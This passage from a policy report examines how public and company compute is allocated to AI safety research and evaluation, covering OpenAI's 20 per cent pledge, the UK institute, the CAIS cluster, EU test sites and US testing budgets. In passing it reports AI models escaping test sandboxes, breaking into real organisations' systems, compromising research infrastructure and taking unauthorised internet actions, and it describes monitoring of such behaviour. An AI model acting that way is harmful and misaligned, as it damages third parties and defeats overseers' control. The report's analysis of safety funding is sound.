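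Some of these companies work on security or assurance, but the applicants also include developers of frontier models, drug discovery platforms and computing infrastructure. Most of the extra hours will probably go to capability work. AIRR's two machines had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at their launch. Unless the government had new capacity ready, the extra hours came from idle time or from other users. Without figures for each track, outsiders cannot tell whether the Institute lost any hours.

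The second change came in July, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. A larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over most of its work, including AIRR. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Markson reports in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026) that ministers announced the reorganisation in a written statement.

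Until then, one secretary of state had been responsible for the computers, the Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, and could settle disputes between them alone. Now the Institute reports to the centre of government, while the business department controls time on the computers. The Institute may gain influence from being close to the prime minister, or a department with a mandate for growth may be less willing to help it. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the centre and the department share control of the Sovereign AI Fund. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds posts in both and would be the natural person to settle disagreements.

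The reorganisation drew criticism from people close to the Institute. Raconteur quotes Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, calling it "a big mistake", and reports that Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that DSIT had made sense as a department. In the House of Lords, an urgent question pressed the government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science, according to Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026). These critics were concerned about losing staff, time and direction across government rather than about the Institute's share of AIRR. But losing staff would affect that share too, because the Institute needs engineers to use any machine time it has.

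### How secure the safety track is

The main advantage of a policy paper is speed. The government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 and doubled its start-ups' machine time in June. Legislation in Brussels and Washington has moved far more slowly. If a serious incident showed that the Institute needed three times as much computing power, ministers willing to displace other users could supply it within weeks.

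Ministers could cut the Institute's time just as quickly, and probably with less publicity, since they tend to announce increases, as they did for the start-ups at London Tech Week. Abolishing the Institute's track would contradict the Roadmap, which they presented to Parliament, and people would notice. If they cut the track from 10 per cent of the machine to 3 per cent, the Institute would still have dedicated access and the Roadmap would need no amendment. The Institute is part of the government, so it could hardly sue over the cut. The Roadmap therefore protects the track's existence fairly well, but not its size.

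Uncertain demand is a reason not to fix a number by law, as it was for NAIRR. For example, the Institute may need little time on Isambard-AI when it tests a model on the developer's own computers. But uncertain demand doesn't justify keeping the current number secret. Publishing an annual total for each track would let Parliament notice a cut and reveal almost nothing about any one test.

Members of Parliament can ask for the figures without waiting for a new policy. When one asked about AIRR's capacity in April 2026, Narayan replied within six days with the number of chips in each machine. A question about the hours each track received in the past year would be no harder to answer, unless the government objected on security grounds.

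### Dividing a resource twenty times as large

The planned expansion of AIRR from 21 to 420 exaFLOPS will make the missing figure for the Institute's share matter more. The promise of dedicated access could mean either a fixed percentage of the total or a fixed amount of compute. If the Institute had 10 per cent of the original capacity, or 2.1 exaFLOPS, a fixed percentage would grow to 42 exaFLOPS, twice AIRR's entire capacity at launch. A fixed amount would stay at 2.1 exaFLOPS, only 0.5 per cent of the new total.

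Much of the new capacity is still to come. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sought a host for a £750 million machine, with a first phase in early 2028 and a second in the financial year 2029–30. It will include many chips designed to run finished models, which should suit evaluation well. The government will keep control of access and allocate computing time under AIRR's general policy, so the host will not be able to claim a share as an EU country can.

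Security certification may delay the Institute's use of the machine. The department will consider hosts that can obtain the required certificates by December 2028, several months after the first phase is due to open. Until the machine is certified, a company would have good reason to keep an unreleased model off it, regardless of how many hours the Institute had been allocated.

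## OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge and the Center for AI Safety's cluster

The British government promised machine time for safety without publishing an amount. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pledged 20 per cent in July 2023 but did not say how it would measure or deliver the time. The team that expected the time reportedly got very little and lasted ten months. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, runs a small cluster solely for safety research. No law requires either arrangement.

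### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team needed more processors than most safety teams because it planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute".

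OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. It first said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort", which most readers would take to mean the new team. Further down the announcement, it said the 20 per cent was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years, and that it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, other teams' work could count if it concerned the control of very advanced systems. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT seems to fall outside both versions, because OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to that work.

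The 20 per cent applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023. The company did not say how much that was, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It also did not name anyone to measure the share. An outsider therefore couldn't convert the pledge into GPU-hours.

A share of a fixed base shrinks as the total grows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and set aside 20 of them. Once its total reaches 1,000 units, safety's part is

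20 ÷ 1,000 = 2 per cent

OpenAI would still be keeping its pledge. Its total compute has grown fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier.

It was also unclear how the pledge applied across its four years. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that a person familiar with the team told Fortune nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent in each year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The table shows what each reading would give, using invented yearly totals for OpenAI of 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 units.

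| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Safety researchers would get four times as much compute under the first reading as under either of the other two, and under the third they would wait three years for most of their compute.

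### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but these sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI had apparently never set aside the pledged compute in its budget, so the team had to compete with other teams for processors.

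In December 2023, the team published its one notable paper, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. A source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most of the sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI soon rehired Altman, but Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One source disagreed and said the shortages had existed from the start, which would mean Sutskever's influence had done little to prevent them. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after the company announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work.

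Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. But Leike complained under his own name, and a later New Yorker investigation supports their accounts. According to Tech Brew, the investigation put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so the team may have received even less computing power than that share suggests.

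Even so, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI has broken the pledge as written. The four years end in July 2027, and the company could in theory supply nearly all the promised compute in the final year, though that would not help the team it recruited in 2023.

### How the company restated the pledge

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. In Kahn's account of their reply, they did not address how much compute the team had received.

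In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators then asked OpenAI what steps it was taking if it was keeping its 20 per cent commitment, and what percentage it was giving to safety research if it was not. OpenAI could therefore say it was keeping the commitment without giving a percentage. On 31 July 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

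Altman, quoted by NDTV, said OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". His wording changed two terms of the original pledge. It covered safety in general, so work on ChatGPT's everyday safeguards could count, and it omitted the words "secured to date". If Altman meant 20 per cent of the current total, the promise had grown from 20 units to 200 out of 1,000. If he still meant 20 per cent of the 2023 base, the amount was unchanged but more teams could draw on it. The second reading seems more likely, since he presented the commitment as what the company had said the previous July.

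### What OpenAI and Anthropic report now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure is more informative than OpenAI's pledge, which never had a measurement like this with a stated period and base.

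The estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic made it itself. The 6 per cent is also a share of research compute only. If, hypothetically, research used 60 per cent of the company's processors and customers used the rest, safety work would take 3.6 per cent of the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that AI companies should make public. The company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor such figures, but it hasn't promised to keep safety's share at 6 per cent or any other level.

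OpenAI has published a newer 20 per cent figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. In August 2026 it described automated monitors that look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour while its models run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. If the monitored inference used 30 of the company's 100 units of compute, the monitors would need about 6 more units. The monitors are also a safeguard on the company's current work, so a researcher with an idea for a new alignment method gets none of that compute.

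### Where the compute went when training paused

OpenAI slowed some of its training in the summer of 2026, which could have freed processors for safety research. On 20 July it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, restored it with restrictions, and paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it further restricted Astra, a forthcoming model that it feared might be dangerously good at hacking.

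OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute in reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. But total compute for reinforcement learning had fallen sharply by then, so this was most of a smaller amount. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment projects to its new secure systems first, which let them restart sooner but did not necessarily give them more processors.

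The figures for the week after 7 August are more precise. The GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2 per cent and offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had started with nearly three times Astra's allocation. If Astra had 100 units and the others 293:

- Astra lost 59 units.
- The other models gained 50.
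- The total fell from 393 units to 384, or by about 2 per cent.

OpenAI attributes the shift to researchers who moved some training and experiments to models without the new restrictions. It doesn't say how much of that work concerned safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the compute had "moved rather than stopped", which seems right. The restrictions governed what researchers could do with Astra, and no rule assigned the freed processors to safety, so the processors went to whoever had work ready to run. OpenAI published these figures on 6 September, before it paused training again later that month, so the figures can't show where the compute went the second time.

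### Proposals for a fixed minimum

Some people outside the companies want a required share. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that companies conduct openly (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Other researchers have called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. A safety team's share of compute can be much smaller than its share of the budget. Suppose a company spends £70 million on research computing and £30 million on staff. A third of that budget is £33.3 million. If the safety team spends £20 million of this on salaries, it has £13.3 million left for computing, or 19 per cent of the company's research compute.

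Setting a minimum share for safety research also means taking compute from other uses. Gan, an economist, modelled mathematically a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator that tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much. Taking compute from capability research delays each new capability, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it. But the company then spends longer at each level of risk, and customers wait longer for better models. In the model, if customers would gain a great deal from the finished technology, the extra safety compute should come from them, because losing it now harms them less than delay would. If they would gain less, some should come from capability research as well.

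In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers, with the most taken early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much risk an extra GPU-hour of safety research removes, so these results illustrate the trade-off and aren't forecasts. For anyone drafting a rule, a more useful result is that committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research will work has little downside in the model, unless safety work also makes models more capable, as much of it does.

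Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose measuring and limiting capability work. Companies would log every use of their processors, convert different chips to a common unit and publish how they divided their compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the published division. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capability work even if it also helped safety, which removes much of the incentive to relabel projects. Companies would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that they had not classed as capability work.

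This would be a large improvement on a blog post, but it is better suited to enforcing a maximum for capability work than a minimum for safety work. In one of Dean and Larsen's hypothetical examples, research without capability effects takes 4 per cent of a company's compute. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company could report a safety share of 4 per cent while using almost no compute for safety. The same error would matter much less for capability research, which takes 64 per cent.

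A ceiling also does not specify who gets the compute it frees. In the same proposal's example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute and customers receive 51 per cent, so most of what the researchers lose goes to customers. A company could obey the ceiling without hiring another safety researcher.

### A cluster with one purpose

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) avoids most of these problems by running a cluster with no capability researchers on it. The cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, an older model, which would supply about 2 million GPU-hours a year if all of them were available 90 per cent of the time. Access is free, and a team helps users. The users include professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. Researchers have used the cluster to show, for example, how to bypass GPT-4's safety guardrails automatically.

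CAIS doesn't say on its cluster pages who pays for the cluster, although the acknowledgement it asks users to print refers to "the sponsors". By September 2025 it was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Researchers with other funders couldn't apply, even if the cluster had spare capacity.

CAIS staff must approve each project in advance. CAIS's rules exclude work that improves general capabilities and work that improves safety only by making a model more capable. Anyone who uses the cluster for an unapproved purpose faces suspension. The staff have some discretion in borderline cases, and they have supported a project on detecting malicious Android apps.

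Approved projects have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, but in practice the queue limits how much they can use. If 20 projects always had jobs waiting and the scheduler treated them equally, each would get about 101,000 GPU-hours a year, compared with about 404,000 if there were only five. Shares adjust as demand changes, without anyone having to revise them.

Several other rules keep large users from taking over:

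- A job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer one.
- The scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, though staff can raise it.
- Access lasts for one or two four-month periods, after which the project leader must apply for an extension.
- Leaders must report on their research three times a year to keep their access.

The 48-hour limit also helps users with urgent work, because most running jobs will finish within two days. At Aalto University, a user may wait three to five days. The reviews fall just after the deadlines for the main machine-learning conferences. In the weeks before those deadlines, demand is so high that users may be unable to reserve any GPUs.

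### What a single purpose protects, and what it costs

The cluster protects safety researchers against the kind of refusal that OpenAI's team reportedly met, because its users compete with other safety researchers rather than with product launches. This protection depends on CAIS keeping its purpose and its funding, and CAIS could change the rules without asking its users. But an organisation founded to work on AI safety has much less reason to change them than a company that sells AI models.

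The main drawback of the CAIS cluster is its small size. It could not run an evaluation that needed 200,000 GPU-hours in two weeks, because all 256 processors running without a break would supply only 86,000 hours in that time. Isambard-AI could do it with about a ninth of its chips. If a company had 100,000 processors, 1 per cent of them would be nearly four times as many as CAIS has. OpenAI's team may well have had more computing power than all CAIS users combined, even while managers were turning down its requests.

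Strict rules about purpose can exclude safety work too. OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human would probably fail the CAIS test, because such a system would need better general reasoning. A researcher who believed in that approach would have to find processors elsewhere. CAIS also can't lend idle time to researchers in other fields, such as biologists, without changing its rules, so it has no obvious way to earn hours or money in return.

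Ageing hardware creates a harder problem. The Kempner Institute expects its equipment to last about five years, and when a cluster that only safety researchers use needs replacing, funders of safety research must pay the whole price. Safety researchers with a percentage of a larger machine would benefit when other users paid for an upgrade. The CAIS cluster will stay at 256 processors until a sponsor buys more. That is about 1 per cent of the number in the largest EU AI factory now, and would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of the number in a gigafactory with 100,000.

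## Evaluation facilities and who pays for them

An evaluation team with plenty of processors may still be unable to test a new model, because the developer controls access and few people know how to run the hardest tests. Different parties usually pay for what an evaluation needs besides processors. The EU and its member states share the cost of sites that test AI products on farms and in hospitals. The American and British governments pay the staff of their own testing institutes, while developers supply the models. Developers also bring in outside testers. In July 2026 Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations in a single day, including those that outside partners ran.

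### What a test needs besides processors

Testers measuring how well a model can hack computer systems often use a version with reduced safeguards, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do. They therefore need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the model should not be able to leave. Under the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a cyber sandbox should normally have only one outside connection, to the interface that programs use to send requests to the model. The model runs on the developer's side of that connection, so an outside tester of an unreleased model may need few processors of its own and depends on the developer for most of the computing.

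Sandboxes can fail in simple ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the test environment, run by its evaluation partner Irregular, was connected to the internet. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither had checked whether the environment was isolated.

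Specialist staff are scarce, especially in government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some tests also need staff with security clearances, as nuclear weapons questions do at the Department of Energy.

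The table shows how easily each part could move to another purpose. The times are rough estimates, except for the two from Anthropic's pause.

| Part of the facility | Can it serve another purpose? | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Yes, if the software and security rules fit | Hours or days |
| Sandbox | Yes, for similar tests, after new checks | Up to 39 days for Anthropic's outside cyber tests |
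| Specialist staff | Partly, since a hacking expert can't judge a biology test | Weeks within one organisation, months to hire |
| Access to an unreleased model | Only if the developer agrees | Withdrawn in a day in July 2026 |
| Security clearance | Yes, for work at the same level | At once for people who hold one, months for others |

A rule that reserves GPU-hours for evaluation covers only the first row.

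### Europe's test sites for farms, hospitals, factories and cities

The EU has four testing and experimentation facilities, one each for agriculture and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. Each is a network of sites where companies try out AI products in realistic conditions. The Union contributes €110 million over five years, and national and other sources match it, according to *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions*, which the European Office of Cyprus published at the launch in June 2023. Agriculture, health and manufacturing each had €30 million of Union money available, and cities had €20 million.

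Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* sets out the funding rules. Charité, the Berlin hospital that coordinates the health facility, copied most of the page from the European Commission's guidance. The EU pays half of each partner's eligible costs, which include equipment, software and salaries. Each partner must find the other half before applying, usually from its national or regional government, and bears the risk if that money doesn't arrive. The grants don't cover buildings, which some governments fund separately. Luxembourg, for example, subsidises companies that build or modernise test sites, as described in Guichet.lu's *Investment aid for testing and experimentation infrastructures*.

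Access to EuroHPC's supercomputers depends on national contributions, but access to these facilities does not. The health facility has 52 partners in nine countries, and Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health* lists six countries that provide national funding. A small firm from any other EU country can use it on the same terms as a German one. Open access makes the network more useful, but it also gives each government a reason to let other countries pay.

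The prices follow from state-aid law, which restricts public subsidies to businesses. An EU regulation exempts some kinds of aid from advance approval by the Commission. To stay within it, the facilities pass the aid on to the small and medium firms that use them. Each site draws up a price list, and the difference between the list price and what a small firm pays counts as aid to that firm. If a test has a list price of €20,000:

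- A small firm that pays nothing has received €20,000 in aid.
- A small firm that pays €5,000 has received €15,000.
- A large company pays the full €20,000 and receives no aid.

The facility records the aid and gives the firm a certificate. LNE, a French test laboratory, deducts the subsidy from its prices. Small firms can count on free tests only while the grants last, and the health facility's five years of funding began in January 2023. When the grants end, the sites are supposed to support themselves, so a small firm could face the full price from 2028.

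### Could these sites test general-purpose models?

The sites could test some uses of a general-purpose model. For example, a hospital site could check whether an assistant built on a large language model handles patient records correctly, but it could not easily find out whether the underlying model would help someone make a weapon, because it lacks the necessary staff and access to unreleased models.

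The grants also limit the sites' use of Union money to a fixed sector and to products at "technology readiness levels" 6 to 8 on a nine-point scale of closeness to market. Products at these levels already work in the laboratory and need trials in real conditions. The sites need another source of funding for services to products at other levels.

Sites can share their equipment with other users, but the subsidy doesn't follow the equipment. If a site uses a server half the time for the funded tests, only half of its cost is eligible. Suppose the server costs €1 million over the life of the project:

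- At 50 per cent use, €500,000 is eligible, and the Union and national funders pay €250,000 each.
- At 25 per cent use, €250,000 is eligible, and they pay €125,000 each.

If the operator reallocated a quarter of the server's time to a team testing general-purpose models, that team would have to contribute €250,000 to keep the site from losing money. The operator can therefore repurpose its machines fairly quickly, provided someone else covers the cost.

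The Commission has much more freedom before it awards a grant. It had planned a call for a facility to test generative AI, with a budget of €10 million according to *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, a summary by the consultancy Tiko Pro. In March 2026 the Commission replaced that plan by its own decision, and no grant holder had to agree because no grant had been awarded. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026) instead provides €16 million for a facility that covers sectors outside the existing four, including generative AI. Member states may match that sum.

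The new facility will still test applications rather than the general abilities of a model. It will serve companies with headquarters in the EU or in countries associated with the funding programme, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not use it directly. A European firm could, however, bring in a product built on one of their models. The Commission plans the call for 2027, so the first tests are unlikely before 2028.

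### What governments and developers each contribute

The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

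Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute than the United States spends on CAISI. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American figure, or just under $60 million, and its staff at more than three times the American number. The two reports may have used different years or exchange rates. The British institute also has its own track on the country's public AI computers.

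Neither budget shows the full cost of testing, because developers also give the institutes access to unreleased models and contribute engineers' time to the joint work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits such partnerships with finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's safeguards, and argues that they work best when the technical teams cooperate closely.

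The developers provide all this voluntarily. *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (Brooks Pierce, 2026) explains that an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, up to 30 days before release, but doesn't require it. Suppose the government spends $1 million on staff time for a test, and the developer spends $1 million on computing and engineering. If the developer then withdraws the model, the government's contribution is worth almost nothing, but the developer can keep testing the model without the government.

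### How appropriations law limits the American centre

US agencies may spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. An agency needs statutory authority to move money from one appropriation to another. Moving money within an appropriation, called reprogramming, is easier but usually requires notifying the congressional appropriations committees.

In the explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 spending act, Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. The minimum covers NIST's AI research in general, but the centre has only a maximum, so NIST could give it $7 million and still comply.

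Statements like this one are not laws, but agencies normally follow them because the committees that write them also decide next year's budget. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one from a House–Senate conference. NIST must also submit a spending plan, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*.

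The centre's director could probably shift money within its $10 million annual budget if it suddenly needed to test more for biological than for cyber risks. But if the centre needed $15 million, NIST would have to approach the committees, even if it had money to spare elsewhere. NIST does have larger AI projects. Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights* reports that in December 2025 NIST announced $20 million, twice the testing centre's budget, for two centres on manufacturing and the security of critical infrastructure.

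### What H.R. 9363 would change

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The 16 June draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 but sets aside no machine time. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

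The draft would let the centre's director evaluate American and foreign models for cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and any other AI system the director considers relevant, so a change in priorities would not need a new law. But developers would take part by voluntary agreement, and no government body could use the information they supplied to regulate them. The director could publish evaluations but would need a developer's consent to release information it had provided.

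Staffing is less flexible, because the Commerce Department could hire at most 15 experts outside the usual federal rules on recruitment and pay, though it could appoint other staff on normal terms. If each expert cost $400,000 a year, an invented figure, all 15 would cost $6 million, or 30 per cent of the $20 million. With a budget of $100 million, the same 15 would take 6 per cent, and the centre would have to spend most of the increase on ordinary staff, contractors or computing.

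Obernolte, the sponsor of this bill and of the CREATE AI Act, tried to change both limits at the committee meeting. He called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year and no cap on experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew both amendments, saying the right figures could not yet be known. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher budget and promised to work on it before the bill went further. In July Obernolte still estimated that the centre needed close to $100 million.

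The House Science Committee gave the centre more work without adding money for it. The committee's record of the meeting shows that members added work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their results, and tracking of AI systems that carry out AI research.

The draft would also close the centre five years after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the centre would close on 1 January 2032, nine months before the end of the last authorised year. A fixed end date forces Congress to review the centre, but it also makes it harder to offer permanent jobs there to people AI companies want to hire.

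### Evaluators whom developers pay or host

A developer can start a new test without an appropriation by hiring a specialist firm, giving it access to a model and providing whatever computing the test requires. Anthropic uses partners such as Irregular because they offer a wider variety of test environments than it could build alone, and an outside opinion of its models.

Anthropic's September 2026 plan would place independent evaluators inside the company. They could see a model while it was still in training and switch tests without negotiating new access each time. This is probably the fastest arrangement available, but the company decides who comes in and can presumably ask them to leave. Its value to the public will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval.

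An evaluator's income can affect its judgement even when nobody asks it to change a report. If a firm earns $6 million of its $10 million income from one developer, losing that client would probably mean dismissing more than half its staff, so its managers would have a strong reason to keep the client happy.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, but a developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would partly address this problem. Independent verification organisations would audit developers with revenue above $500 million, and the government's testing centre would run the system for licensing those organisations. The government could then refuse a licence to a careless auditor, even if the developers paid the fees.

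Auditors will also compete with the institutes for staff. The centre, with 15 specially paid positions, would compete with firms whose clients are legally required to buy audits. More auditors could therefore leave the government with fewer people to supervise them, at least until more specialists are trained.

### The halt of July and August 2026

Anthropic began to review its old test records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It found signs of trouble the same day and stopped all cyber evaluations. It had identified all three incidents by Friday and told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday.

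Internal cyber tests resumed fairly soon, but outside tests of unreleased models took longer. Anthropic announced their return on 31 August without giving the exact restart date. According to Reuters, it called the pause "several weeks". Outside testers were therefore shut out for at most 39 days, a maximum longer than the 30 days of early access in the June executive order. If a developer gave outside testers 30 days with a new model, all during such a pause, they could not run their cyber tests before release.

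It isn't publicly known what happened to the evaluators' capacity in those weeks. Anthropic doesn't say whether Irregular's specialists or those at other testing organisations sat idle, worked for other developers or helped to repair the test environments. It also doesn't say who paid for their time. The cost of idle staff could be considerable. For a firm with 20 specialists who each cost $300,000 a year,

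20 × $300,000 × 39 ÷ 365 = $641,096

or about $641,000. A firm paid by the test would bear that loss itself, while a firm on an annual fee would pass it on to the developer. At a government institute, taxpayers would cover it.

Some of the evaluators' skills were still needed during the halt. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape from each sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access, before the real tests begin. A specialist who tested models for hacking ability could have spent August testing sandboxes instead. People who test for biological risks may not have been affected, since the halt covered only cyber evaluations.

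The new conditions also make each outside test more expensive. Evaluators must check that a test can be solved, state its limits in every prompt and monitor the model continuously while it runs. OpenAI reported that its own monitoring used a fifth as much computing as the runs being monitored. At that rate, a test of 200,000 GPU-hours would need another 40,000 for monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say who will pay for this extra work. A large institute can probably pay for it, but a small non-profit group might have to run fewer tests.

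Anthropic had already reassigned staff internally on a larger scale. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set conditions before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. No government institute could reassign 150 engineers, and the American one might not have that many people. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents occurred.

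### Independence, speed and access

Public funding makes a tester less dependent on the companies it examines, but more dependent on the government. The White House removed the American centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, which would have left developers with little reason to pressure the testers over findings they disliked. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press.

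The British institute has had more visible results than the American centre. In the documents they publish with new models, OpenAI and Anthropic both list weaknesses that the institute found. Transformer counts none from the American centre in the same documents. The institute's larger budget and staff probably explain part of the difference. But the public learns of these findings through documents the developers write.

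Public funding didn't prevent accidents either. On 4 August the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

Developer funding brings earlier access and faster changes of plan, which matter most in the last weeks before a release. But a public institute that relies on voluntary access can lose it as quickly as a hired firm. Anthropic's pause covered outside cyber tests of its unreleased models in general, so a government tester would also have had to wait unless the company made an exception. More public money would let such a tester keep its staff during a pause and, if its government allowed, publish an unwelcome result. To continue testing, it would also need a contract or law requiring the developer to provide the model.

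## Reservoirs built for several purposes

Shared AI facilities are only a few years old, and their partners have rarely tried to change an agreed division against another partner's wishes. Users of American reservoirs have sought such changes for decades, often in court. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (the Corps) operates reservoirs for flood control, hydroelectric power, navigation and city water. Congress names a reservoir's purposes when it authorises the dam, but decades later a growing city may want water that the planners meant for power.

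The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2018) reports that its reservoirs can hold about 403 million acre-feet, of which about 3 per cent is for cities and industry. (An acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres.) Customers had already contracted for about 95 per cent of that share, so a city that needs more storage will often have to take it from another purpose.

### How far the comparison holds

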